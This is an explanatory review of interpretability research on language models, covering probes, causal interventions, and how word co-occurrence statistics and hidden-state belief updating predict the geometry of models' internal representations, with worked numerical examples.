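# Predicting what language models represent internally and how it affects their behaviour

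## What is an internal representation, and what counts as predicting one?

A language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to possible next pieces of a text. To compute these probabilities, the network first turns the text into many lists of numbers, called activations. An internal representation is the way these numbers encode a piece of information, such as the country a sentence is about. Developers design the training process, but not the representations it produces.

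Mechanistic interpretability studies how networks compute with internal representations. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) defines understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or to reach some other practical goal. Prediction is therefore part of what the field means by understanding. It is also useful in practice because behavioural tests cover a finite set of inputs, and a deployed model will receive inputs that nobody tested.

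### From a sentence to a probability

Most current language models are transformers, networks that process text in a stack of layers. A tokenizer first splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary. In the fragment "The capital of France is", each of the five words is probably one token. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes, for example, a transformer called gpt-oss-120b with a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, 36 layers, and a vector (a list) of 2,880 numbers for each token.

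The starting vectors come from a table, the embedding matrix, which holds one row per vocabulary item. At this point the vector for "France" is the same in every sentence. The layers then revise it. In the standard account, which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out equation by equation, each layer makes two additions to the vector x of a token:

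x′ = x + attention(x, vectors of earlier tokens)

x″ = x′ + feedforward(x′)

Attention moves information between tokens. Each layer of gpt-oss-120b has 64 attention heads, and each head uses learned matrices to compute a query, a key and a value from every vector. The head takes the dot product (the sum of the products of matching numbers) of the query at "is" with the key at each token so far. Softmax turns these scores into weights by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. The head averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by another matrix, and adds the result to the vector at "is". If the weight on "France" is large, the head copies some information about France into that vector, which the model uses to predict the next token.

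The feed-forward block works on one token at a time. It takes the dot product of the token's vector with many learned patterns, passes each result through a non-linear function, and adds a learned output vector for each pattern in proportion to how strongly it matched. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at "is" by an unembedding matrix. This gives 201,088 scores, one per vocabulary item, which softmax turns into probabilities. A competent model gives "Paris" a high probability.

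Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running vector the residual stream. Since every block only adds to it, the stream at any depth is the sum of the original embedding and all earlier outputs. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that the stream is the only channel through which components communicate across layers and positions, which is why researchers so often take their measurements there. Even five tokens across 36 layers produce 518,400 numbers to examine.

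Some models have more than one residual stream. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion parameters, has four in parallel. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, found that a typical block in this model effectively uses about two of the four, and that the four hold vectors pointing in clearly different directions. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) points out that most interpretability methods assume a single stream and do not transfer directly to such designs. Results from single-stream models need to be tested again in models with several streams.

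### Concepts as directions

There is little reason to expect a single number in the residual stream, such as the 1,207th, to stand for a concept such as France. Elhage and colleagues observe that one could rotate the whole stream, and every matrix that interacts with it, without changing anything the model does, so single coordinates have no special status. A direction is a better candidate for representing a concept because it rotates along with everything else. If u is a vector of length 1 and h is an activation, the dot product u·h measures how far h extends along u. The linear representation hypothesis is the proposal that models encode concepts as directions, with u·h as the strength of the concept.

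The best-known illustration of the linear representation hypothesis predates transformers. In some early networks, the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equalled "man" minus "woman", as if one fixed step led from female to male. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the later evidence, including a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet. Researchers found it with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. Raising the activation along that direction made the model more likely to write about the bridge.

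The survey separates a strong form of the hypothesis, that all features have linear directions, from a weak form, that some do. The strong form is false as stated, because days of the week lie on a circle in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, and numbers in addition problems lie on a spiral in GPT-J and two other models. Researchers call the arrangement of activation vectors relative to one another the geometry of a representation. The weak form is almost impossible to refute. Lee and colleagues therefore want each claim to specify one model, one location in it, one feature and one set of data, which seems right and takes little effort.

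### Reading a direction with a probe

A linear probe is a simple classifier that someone trains on activations while the model itself stays fixed. For a yes-or-no property the usual formula is

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here h is the activation, p is the estimated probability that the property holds, and the weights w and the offset b come from fitting labelled examples. Another method needs less computation because it skips the fitting. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), a study of diffusion language models, subtracts the average activation over failed attempts at a problem from the average over successful ones, then scores a new attempt by projecting its activation onto the difference.

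*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) uses a linear probe because a more powerful classifier might reach high accuracy through complicated boundaries that match no direction in the residual stream. But even a good linear probe may not recover the direction along which the model stores a concept. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) gives the example of "cat" and "happy". If the directions that store them overlap, the best probe for "cat" is at right angles to the "happy" direction, so that happiness doesn't affect the reading. The best vector for reading a concept may therefore be the wrong one to add when trying to change that concept.

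Researchers commonly score probes by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random positive case outscores a random negative one:

AUROC = Pr[score(positive) > score(negative)]

Suppose three positive cases score 3.1, 2.6 and 1.7, and two negative cases score 1.9 and 0.8. The positive case scores higher in five of the six positive-negative pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC measures only ranking, so a probe with an AUROC of 1 can still put every case on the same side of p = 0.5.

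Information is readable if a probe can recover it better than chance, but the model may not use it. Lee and colleagues distinguish whether a model forms a representation, which probes can test, from whether it uses that representation, which requires an intervention to test.

### Changing an activation

A toy example can illustrate the three common interventions. Suppose a model reads "The capital of France is", and its activation at "is" consists of two numbers. The direction u = (0.6, 0.8) encodes the country, with a value of 3 for France and 1 for Italy. The direction v = (−0.8, 0.6), at right angles to u, encodes the question, with a value of 2 for "capital" and −1 for "language". Later layers treat a country value above 2 as France and a question value above 0.5 as "capital". The activation for "The capital of France is" is therefore 3u + 2v = (0.2, 3.6), and the activation for "The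 language of Italy is" is u − v = (1.4, 0.2).

Removing a direction means subtracting whatever the activation has along it: h − (u·h)u. Steering means adding a fixed steering vector, the same for every input: h + s. The interchange intervention instead runs the model on two inputs, a base and a source, and gives the base run part of the source's activation:

h_new = (I − P) h_base + P h_source

P is the projection onto the subspace (one direction or several) that supposedly holds the variable, and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. For a single direction, given by the unit vector u, Ph = (u·h)u. Dropping the last term gives the formula for removal. With the France sentence as base and the Italy sentence as source, the toy model behaves as follows.

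| Change to the base activation | New activation | Country value | Question value | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.2, 3.6) | 3 | 2 | Paris |
| Remove u | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 | 2 | Rome |
| Add the steering vector −2u | (−1.0, 2.0) | 1 | 2 | Rome |
| Interchange along u | (−1.0, 2.0) | 1 | 2 | Rome |
| Interchange of the first number | (1.4, 3.6) | 3.72 | 1.04 | Paris |
| Interchange of the second number | (0.2, 0.2) | 0.28 | −0.04 | Italian |

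Only the swap along u replaces the country with the source's own value and leaves the question unchanged. The answer "Rome" is informative because neither input would have produced it. Swapping raw coordinates either fails to change the answer or changes the question as well as the country. Removal also yields "Rome", but only because it sets the country to zero, which is still a value, and the later layers of this model happen to treat that value as Italy. Steering works here because the step has the right length for a sentence about France. Adding the same vector to a sentence about Italy would give a country value of −1, which no ordinary input produces.

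In a real model, nobody knows u in advance. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which learns it. The researcher writes down a hypothesis as a small causal model, here "country and question together determine the answer", and chooses how many dimensions the variable may occupy. For every pair of inputs, the hypothesis implies an answer after the swap. DAS performs the swap in the real network with a trial subspace, measures how far the output is from the implied answer, and adjusts the subspace by gradient descent while the network's weights stay frozen. The final score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps that produce the implied answer.

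Geiger and colleagues tried this on a small network trained to classify whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, either both equal or both unequal. DAS found subspaces for the two equality relations with up to 100% accuracy, while the best brute-force search over groups of neurons reached 60%. These figures come from the same data used to train the alignment. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the safer practice of scoring on new interventions.

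The 2023 paper also tested DAS on untrained networks that performed at chance. DAS could not raise the accuracy when the hidden layer was small, but it could when the layer was orders of magnitude wider than the 16-number input, so a large enough search space yields some success from random structure. In BERT, an older language model, the paper found that an apparent variable for "this word entails that word" split almost perfectly into two parts that encoded only which words were present. A high score therefore shows that the swap works as the hypothesis implies, but does not establish what the subspace encodes. A reasonable minimum for calling part of an activation causal is that changing it alters the output more than a matched random change does.

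### Five things to predict

Work on "predicting representations" covers at least five different tasks:

1. Predicting the geometry from the training data. A theory starts from statistics of the text and derives, say, that the months should lie on a circle.
2. Predicting one model's representations from another's. This depends on how far separately trained networks learn the same features, which some researchers conjecture they do.
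3. Predicting behaviour from activations. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, for instance, estimate from activations whether a model's answer is correct.
4. Predicting the effect of an edit, which includes its side effects on everything the edit was not supposed to touch.
5. Predicting the effect of further training from the model as it is now. Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a narrower set of examples) mostly makes shallow changes to existing representations, which gives some hope here.

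Success at one task doesn't guarantee success at the next. A theory might exactly derive the circle in which a model represents the months without showing whether the model ever uses it. Similarly, an activation pattern might reliably indicate wrong answers even if researchers can't use it to correct them.

### Prediction and explanation after the fact

Researchers have explained many things about neural networks that they had not foreseen. For example, Sharkey and colleagues mention a small transformer that learned modular addition (adding numbers on a clock face) using a Fourier transform, a strategy that people understood only in retrospect. Such findings can be correct and valuable, but they are not yet predictions, which must meet three further conditions.

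A claim about what a model represents counts as a prediction only if it is fixed before the result is known. Linear probes on OthelloGPT, a network trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, reached only 62 to 75% accuracy at classifying whether a square held a black or a white piece. They reached 99% when the labels were changed to "mine" and "yours", relative to the player. The second set of labels clearly describes that network better, but if researchers can change the definition whenever a score is low, no score can count against the hypothesis. "Mine and yours" becomes a prediction when someone fixes it first and then tests it on another network or by intervention.

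The test also has to use cases that played no part in building the predictor. GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test and under 30% in a larger one, according to Lee and colleagues. Test data can also leak into the predictor in subtle ways. *A Heckler in the Hidden State* follows good practice by keeping all attempts at one problem on the same side of the split between fitting and testing, but it picks its best layer using the same scores it reports. The best of many noisy scores is too high on average. A stricter test uses out-of-distribution inputs, which differ systematically from those used for fitting. For example, Huang and colleagues fit their predictors on questions about prices in dollars and test them on the same questions with a lira sign.

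The last check is a comparison with a simple baseline. An AUROC of 0.85 for spotting wrong answers adds little if the model's own output probabilities, which need no access to activations, score 0.84. Huang and colleagues include such confidence scores among their baselines. For an intervention, the baseline can be a random direction of the same size or, as in the DAS experiment, an untrained network. Sharkey and colleagues regard fair comparison on real tasks, without cherry-picking, as the highest standard for interpretability tools, but in early 2025 they still found it relatively uncommon.

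## Can the geometry of a representation be derived from the training text?

The geometry can be derived from the training text for some groups of words. In language models, the representations of months, years, places and categories of living things form patterns that follow from how often pairs of words appear near each other in text. The mathematics is close to exact for word embeddings, simple models that give each word one fixed vector. Large language models show many of the same patterns, but nobody has yet derived them for a full transformer.

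*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) supplied the central derivation. It goes first from word counts to vectors, then from a symmetry in the counts to a shape.

### From word counts to vectors

Suppose someone counts how often words i and j appear within a few words of each other in a large body of text. Let P_ij be the resulting probability for the pair, and P_i and P_j the probabilities of the single words. If the two words had nothing to do with each other, P_ij would equal P_i P_j. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M* measures the departure from that:

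M*_ij = (P_ij − P_i P_j) / [½ (P_ij + P_i P_j)]

Every entry lies between −2 and 2, and a pair of unrelated words gets zero. A pair that appears together three times as often as chance would predict gets 2(3 − 1)/(3 + 1) = 1. The pair's pointwise mutual information, an older measure of association, is close to this, at log 3 ≈ 1.10.

The embedding algorithm word2vec processes text, pulling together the vectors of words that appear together and pushing apart those of unrelated words. Karkada and co-authors showed in 2025 that this approximately amounts to choosing an embedding matrix W, with one row per word, that brings WWᵀ as close as possible to M*. The dot product of two word vectors should then match their entry in M*.

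The best solution uses the eigenvectors of M*. An eigenvector is a list of numbers φ, one per word, that the matrix merely rescales: M*φ = λφ. The scale factor λ is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvectors are ranked by the size of their eigenvalues, the μ-th number in the vector for word i is

W_iμ = φ_μ(i) · √|λ_μ|

The leading eigenvectors of M* therefore give the embeddings, up to a rotation, without any training. Finding them usually takes a computer, but for the months a few lines of algebra are enough.

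### Why the months form a circle

The derivation assumes translation symmetry, which means that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them. January and February then have the same entry as November and December. Write C(d) for the entry of two months d months apart, and number the months m = 0 to 11. As a candidate eigenvector, take the wave cos(2πnm/12), which completes n cycles a year. Multiplying it by the matrix gives, for month m,

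Σ_d C(d) cos(2πn(m + d)/12) = [Σ_d C(d) cos(2πnd/12)] · cos(2πnm/12)

The sine terms cancel because C is the same for d months forwards and d months backwards. The result is the original wave multiplied by the bracket, so the wave is an eigenvector and the bracket is its eigenvalue. The matching sine wave has the same eigenvalue. A cosine and a sine of equal size trace a circle, so the months lie on circles whatever the exact form of C.

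The form of C determines how large each circle is. Karkada and colleagues found that an exponential decay fits the counts from Wikipedia well. They place the year on a line from −1 to 1 whose ends join, so one month is a step of 1/6, and use

C(Δx) = Σ_n exp(−|Δx + 2n| / σ)

where σ sets how slowly the association fades. The sum runs over whole years because "April" near "January" may refer to the January before or the one after. Leaving out a common scale factor, the month at position x then has the coordinates

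a₁cos(πx), a₁sin(πx), a₂cos(2πx), a₂sin(2πx), a₃cos(3πx), …

a_n = √(2σ / (1 + σ²k_n²)), with k_n = πn

The amplitude formula holds in the limit of many evenly spaced words. At σ = 1, a decay length of half a year, C is about 1.16 for neighbouring months and 0.85 for months half a year apart. The amplitudes are √(2/10.87) ≈ 0.43, √(2/40.48) ≈ 0.22 and √(2/89.83) ≈ 0.15. The exact formula for twelve words changes them only slightly, to 0.43, 0.23 and 0.17. With January at x = 0, four of the months have these first three coordinates:

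| Month | a₁cos(πx) | a₁sin(πx) | a₂cos(2πx) |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 0.43 | 0 | 0.22 |
| April | 0 | 0.43 | −0.22 |
| July | −0.43 | 0 | 0.22 |
| October | 0 | −0.43 | −0.22 |

The first two coordinates form a circle in calendar order, with 30 degrees between neighbouring months. The third coordinate rises and falls twice a year, bending the circle into a saddle, a shape researchers had already seen in language models. Higher frequencies add smaller ripples. At these amplitudes, the circle accounts for about 59% of the average squared distance from the centre, so the usual flat picture of the months leaves out the other 41%.

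### Years, maps and linear decoding

Years do not wrap around, so the symmetry breaks at the two ends of the sequence. Karkada and colleagues solved this case for the kernel exp(−|Δx|/σ). The components are still sines and cosines and the amplitude formula is unchanged, but the frequencies are no longer whole multiples of π. For odd-numbered components they satisfy

k_n = (n + 1)π/2 − arctan(σk_n)

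and a similar equation covers the even ones. At σ = 1 the first two frequencies are about 2.03 and 3.29. The first component therefore covers about two-thirds of a wave over the whole period, and the second slightly more than one. Plotted against each other, they bend the line of years into an open horseshoe. Other pairs of components trace looping figures known as Lissajous curves.

The same waves explain why a linear probe can recover the year of an event, or the latitude and longitude of a city, from a model's activations, even if the years lie on a curve. The probe computes a weighted sum, and a weighted sum of sines can approximate a straight line, as in a Fourier series. For a long, evenly spaced sequence, Karkada and colleagues prove that a probe using the r largest components has a squared error of at most about 12/(π²(r − 1)) of the total spread. This bound is 12% for 11 components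 and 6% for 21. On a two-dimensional map the error falls only as 1/√r, so halving it takes about four times as many components. A successful probe for latitude is therefore weak evidence that a model stores latitude along its own direction.

### Predictions against trained models

Karkada and colleagues estimated σ for months and years from the word counts, not the embeddings, so the predicted curves depended only on the text. They then built embeddings for 25,000 words from 2.72 billion tokens of English Wikipedia, and recorded activations in Gemma 2 2B, a Google language model with two billion parameters, on prompts such as "The month of the year is January". The circle of months and the open curve of years appeared in both the embeddings and the activations. For the 48 contiguous US states, the leading components varied slowly across the map, as the theory implies, although they chose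 the decay rate for this case by eye.

The circle was known before the theory, so the theory explains it only after the fact. The Lissajous curves and the rate at which decoding error falls were new predictions, and both held in the Wikipedia embeddings. One mismatch is that the curve has kinks at the years of the two world wars, because Wikipedia discusses them so much. Others come from tokenization, which the theory does not cover. Gemma splits years into digits, which makes its activations for 1735, 1835 and 1935 resemble one another. Its largest component for the states mostly separated two-token names, such as "New York", from the rest, and the researchers set that component aside.

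Most of these comparisons are plots placed side by side. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) measures the agreement between prediction and result for the months, using a smaller Wikipedia corpus of 17 million tokens. The predicted and actual vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.96 (1 means the same direction), compared with 0.35 when the labels were shuffled. The median step between neighbouring months was 31 degrees on the first circle and 66 on the second; the theory predicts 30 and 60.

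Storan and colleagues also extended the proof from cyclic symmetry to other symmetries. In Bach's chorales, the co-occurrence of major and minor chords stays roughly the same when every chord moves up by the same interval or when a mirror image swaps major and minor. The theory then predicts two interleaved circles, and its predictions matched embeddings made from the chorales with a cosine of 0.98. For a transformer trained on chord sequences, the cosine was 0.91, but the researchers took the statistics for that prediction from the model's own activations. This result shows that the activations have the symmetric form, but it doesn't test whether they can be predicted from the music.

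The third case was stars and other objects in the night sky. If co-occurrence depends on distance across the sky, the components should be spherical harmonics, the equivalent of sines and cosines on a sphere. Storan and colleagues found this pattern in the activations of five of seven language models. Embeddings made from four astronomy books matched the true positions with an average cosine of only 0.55, though the books contained just 131,000 tokens.

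### Why the circle survives without pairs of months

Karkada and colleagues tested whether the circle depends only on sentences that mention two months. They describe the test as removing those sentences, but they edited the matrix instead. They set P_ij = P_i P_j for every pair of months, which makes all month-to-month entries of M* zero, and left everything else unchanged. Embeddings with 1,000 numbers per word still placed the months on a circle in the right order, and the dot products between months even came close to the original values of the erased entries.

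Other words supplied the missing information. "Ski" appears more often near "December" than near "August", and "beach" does the reverse. Karkada and colleagues model this by giving each word i a favourite time of year t_i:

P(i | t) = P(i) [1 + g(t − t_i)]

where g peaks at zero. If words occur independently once the season t is fixed, then averaging over the year gives

P_ij / (P_i P_j) = 1 + K(t_i − t_j)

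where K(Δ) is the average of g(u)g(u + Δ) over the year. The symmetry now extends to all seasonal words. With N such words, the leading seasonal eigenvalues grow in proportion to N, whereas the erased block of 12 × 12 entries stays the same size. For large N the change is too small to move the leading eigenvectors much. The argument needs an embedding of moderate size, because vectors with enough numbers to reproduce every entry of the matrix would reproduce the zeros too.

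Further experiments support this explanation. The months and ten strongly seasonal words were enough to rebuild the circle, but the number words "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, were not. Filtering the most direct mentions of a relation from the training text may therefore leave its representation almost intact.

### Hierarchies

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) applies the same method to trees of categories from WordNet, a database that records how nouns are related, for example that a bird is a kind of animal. Nava and Wyart assume that M*_ij is positive, depends only on the number of steps between words i and j in the tree, and falls as that number grows.

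In a tree where "organism" branches into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish", swapping the two branches below any word leaves the matrix unchanged. Some eigenvectors therefore depend only on how deep a word is in the tree, and the others take opposite signs on the two sides of one split. Nava and Wyart prove that the leading eigenvectors for splits are ordered from coarse to fine.

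For this tree they fitted M* = 1.967 · e^(−1.235d), where d is the number of steps between two words in the tree. The largest eigenvalue is about 3.5, and its eigenvector's entries all have the same sign. The eigenvector that separates plants from animals has an eigenvalue of about 2.7, and the two that make finer splits have eigenvalues of 1.8 each. Across many trees of 15 words, the leading components of word2vec-style embeddings and of the rows of Gemma 2B's unembedding matrix matched the prediction much better than a baseline with shuffled words.

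Other researchers had found that the step from a parent concept to its child is nearly at right angles to the parent's own vector. They argued that this arrangement is useful because it lets a model change "bird" to "fish" without disturbing "animal". Nava and Wyart reproduce the near-right angles from co-occurrence alone, which weakens this explanation. The arrangement may still be useful to a model, but it isn't evidence of a special mechanism for hierarchies. Their test excludes words with several meanings and covers only fixed vectors, not activations in context.

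### From word embeddings to transformers

Transformers may learn from pairs of words first, which is one possible reason a theory of pairs could describe them even though they learn from far more than pairs. Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2024), in *A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers*, built copies of a text dataset that preserve only the interactions among up to a chosen number of tokens. In their transformers, the error due to interactions among few tokens levelled off while the models continued to learn interactions among larger numbers of tokens.

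*Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) tested Pythia, a family of models with public checkpoints from throughout training, on artificial text that preserved only the frequencies of single tokens or neighbouring pairs. The models' loss (their prediction error) on this text first fell, then rose again as their predictions came to depend on richer structure. *Position* (2026), a paper on training dynamics, cautions that networks may learn simple patterns first because those patterns are frequent in text, rather than because the networks are biased towards simplicity.

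Simple statistics also still have some influence on trained models' predictions. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) found that trained models still give common words more probability than the preceding words warrant. Larger models' predictions move further from single-word frequencies than smaller models' do.

Im, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, derived the early weights themselves. They analysed a transformer with attention but no feed-forward blocks, starting from very small random weights. After s training steps of size η, its output matrix is approximately sη times a table with the entries

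B_ij = P(i) P(j | i) − P(i)/V

where P(j | i) is the probability that token j directly follows token i, and V is the size of the vocabulary. The attention matrices are products of B and a second table, which records which tokens tend to appear anywhere earlier in the text. The guarantee covers only the start of training, although in experiments the match lasted longer.

Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how far averages go in finished models. For each attention head they computed P_st, the average attention that word s pays to word t across a corpus. They then replaced the head's output for s with

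ẑ_s = Σ_t P_st · v(c_t)

where c_t is the average activation of word t and v is the head's map from an activation to what it copies. Starting from the input embeddings, they repeated this layer by layer and predicted the average activation of each of the 1,000 most common tokens. The table gives the cosine between predicted and actual averages over all layers. The second row replaces attention with plain co-occurrence counts, and the third runs each word through the model without any context.

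| Method | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen-3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 | 0.816 |
| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 | 0.258 |
| No context | 0.797 | 0.686 | 0.521 |

A numerical instability explains part of the low co-occurrence score for Qwen, but even in the other two models, co-occurrence adds only about 0.04 to the score from the word alone. Average attention does better, but computing it requires running the trained model, so it does not predict the model from text. The method also worked less well on two Llama models, mainly because their feed-forward blocks respond differently to an average than to the individual cases that were averaged.

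In a second experiment, Adler and colleagues replaced attention during training with a version of the average that takes account of which words are present but ignores their order. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, the replacement barely increased the loss until about step 128, although the models had already learned a great deal by then. The increase then grew sharply, around the time when Pythia models form induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. At the end of training, the larger models had much lower loss than the smaller ones, but with average attention all three performed similarly. The larger models' advantage therefore came mostly from computation that depends on the particular context, which pair statistics cannot describe.

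### Structure that appears and then fades

The geometry can also change during training. *Structure Before Collapse* (Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis, 2026) starts from a known result called neural collapse. If every input has exactly one correct label and the labels are equally common, long training tends to push the final activations for different labels equally far apart. Long passages of text are nearly always unique, so each has only one observed next word, and the result would seem to rule out any geometry based on meaning.

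The researchers trained small transformers on three artificial languages. The simplest had eight labels, and an input such as "768 Dark_Red Small_Circle" had the label "Red_Circle". After 30 passes through the data, the activations for red circles were closer to those for red squares than to those for blue squares. By 10,000 passes this structure had weakened, and the activations for different labels were becoming equally far apart. Both phases were clearest in the largest models. In a language with nested grammar, narrow models kept more of the early structure.

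No two labels shared an input in this experiment, so shared next words cannot explain why related labels grouped together. The overlap must have come from the inputs, and the co-occurrence theory does not isolate that source of geometry. It is less clear whether the fading matters for large language models, which see most of their training text about once. Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their result applies to these models.

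### The architectural argument for linear readouts

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) propose in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the cause is the transformer's architecture rather than the training text. Transformers read much of their residual stream through fixed matrices, such as the unembedding matrix. Suppose such a readout computes w·h from an activation h, and must give the same result in two contexts with activations h₁ and h₂. Then w·(h₁ − h₂) = 0, so the activations can differ only in directions perpendicular to w. Saurez and colleagues conclude from this that a feature read this way must occupy the same subspace in every context.

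The algebra is right, but the theorem assumes that a linear readout can recover the feature, so it cannot explain why a network makes a feature linearly readable. The experiment by Saurez and colleagues is better evidence. Earlier transformers with the usual linear output had learned modular arithmetic by placing numbers on circles. Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer with a non-linear output network on division modulo 97. It reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%. Some training runs did produce a circle, and in those runs the probe succeeded. A non-linear output therefore allows other arrangements, at least on this task.

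They also used the activation for a word such as "France" as a ready-made direction for recognising descriptions such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower". The best attention head in Llama 3 8B chose correctly among five countries 83% of the time, against 38% for the best head in GPT-2 small. Both figures are optimistic because they report only the best of many heads. The argument also does not extend to features that only steer where attention goes, because that step is not linear.

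### Where the derivation stops

Even for word embeddings, real text violates an assumption in the simple version of the proof, which requires M* to have no negative eigenvalues. In Wikipedia, about half of them are negative. Karkada and colleagues repair the proof by assuming the symmetry separately for the positive and negative parts of M*. Their fitted curves still usually get the overall size of the figure wrong, but they match the relative sizes of the circles and their frequencies.

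The symmetry also needs checking in each case. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (2026) applies the argument to numbers, but states only that waves follow if the similarities depend on distance alone. It does not prove that its data or task produces such similarities. Inferring from a circle that word counts produced it is weaker still, since any process that treats all months alike would give a circle. The erased-months test altered a matrix for word embeddings, not the training text of a language model. Training language models on text with altered co-occurrences would be a more direct test, but *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, notes that such experiments are rare at realistic scale because they are expensive.

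A model may also compute with a different shape from the one derived from the text. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), training on month arithmetic sharpened patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10 rather than 12.

The largest gap concerns context, because pair statistics determine where the circle of months lies but not how a model works out that a particular "May" belongs on it. A word embedding has one vector for "May", which mixes the month with the verb and lies off the circle, so Karkada and colleagues leave it out when they compute the axes for most of their Wikipedia plots. Gemma shows the same distortion when it receives the word alone, but given the prompt "The month of the year is May", it moves the activation towards the circle from layer to layer. Deriving such context-dependent representations requires a theory of what can be inferred from the preceding words, for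 example about the hidden state of the process that produced them.

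## Does learning to predict text make a model track the hidden state behind it?

Small transformers trained on artificial sequences do track the hidden state. They encode a probability distribution over the hidden states of the process that generated the sequence, and researchers derived the geometry of these distributions before looking for it in the models. The evidence from more natural text is weaker. A model can also predict a system almost perfectly without learning a law it can apply to new questions about that system.

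### Why prediction calls for a belief state

The hidden Markov model is the simplest account of text generated from a hidden state. At each step the process is in one of several hidden states. It emits a token and moves to its next state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state.

Suppose a reviewer is either pleased or annoyed and writes only the words "good" and "bad". A pleased reviewer writes "good" with probability 0.8, an annoyed one with probability 0.3. After each word, the mood changes with probability 0.1. For each word x, the matrix T^(x) gives the probability that a reviewer in the mood of row i writes x and moves to the mood of column j. With "pleased" first and a semicolon between rows, the matrices are

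T^(good) = [0.72, 0.08; 0.03, 0.27]

T^(bad) = [0.18, 0.02; 0.07, 0.63]

A reader cannot see the mood but can work out its probability from the words. Researchers call this distribution over hidden states the belief state, η, a technical term that implies nothing about beliefs in the ordinary sense. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, give the Bayesian rule for updating it after a token x:

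η′ = ηT^(x) / (ηT^(x)1)

Here 1 is a column of ones, so the denominator is the total probability of x. Starting from even odds, the text "good bad" gives

"good": (0.5, 0.5) T^(good) = (0.375, 0.175); dividing by 0.55 gives η = (0.682, 0.318)

"bad": (0.682, 0.318) T^(bad) = (0.145, 0.214); dividing by 0.359 gives η = (0.404, 0.596)

The next word is then "good" with probability 0.404 × 0.8 + 0.596 × 0.3 ≈ 0.50. The text "bad good" contains the same words in a different order, but gives η = (0.505, 0.495) and a probability of 0.55. Word counts alone therefore cannot give the best prediction.

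The next-token probabilities are not enough either. Shai and colleagues give the example of a process that repeats a 0, a 1 and a random binary digit. If a predictor has seen only "01" or only "10", the next digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. After "01", however, the digit after next is always 0. After "10", it is 1 if the next digit is 0, and random if the next digit is 1. A predictor that did not distinguish "01" from "10" would do worse one step later.

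For recurrent networks, which carry one vector from token to token and cannot reread the text, this reasoning is a theorem. To predict as well as possible, the network must keep in that vector everything from the past that matters for the future. Transformers can return to earlier tokens through attention, and Shai and colleagues call the implication for them "much less obvious". Even for recurrent networks, the theorem guarantees only that the information is present, not that it lies along linear directions, is separate from everything else, or can be reused by the network for another task.

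### A fractal predicted in advance

Shai and colleagues tested the idea on Mess3, a hidden Markov model with three states and three tokens. Each belief state is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one hidden state. Repeatedly updating the belief state produces points that form a fractal, a pattern that recurs at smaller and smaller scales. They calculated this fractal from the Markov model, trained a transformer on the Markov model's output, and fitted a linear regression to predict the probabilities of the three hidden states from the 64 numbers in the transformer's final residual stream.

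The regression recovered the fractal, even when the researchers fitted it on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the regression placed every point near the centre of the triangle, so the pattern did not come from forcing high-dimensional data into a chosen shape.

In Mess3, though, the next-token probabilities largely determine the belief state, so a model needs much of the fractal just to predict the next token. A harder test uses a process that emits two random digits and then a third that depends on whether they match. Many of its 36 belief states give the same next-token probabilities. No single layer represented the geometry of these states well, but all the layers together did. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) much better than they matched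 distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31).

Shai and colleagues also cite a transformer, with weights a researcher chose by hand, that solves this second task perfectly without representing the belief states linearly. Good prediction therefore doesn't require the linear geometry, although training tends to produce it. The 2024 experiments did not test whether the transformers use the geometry to update anything.

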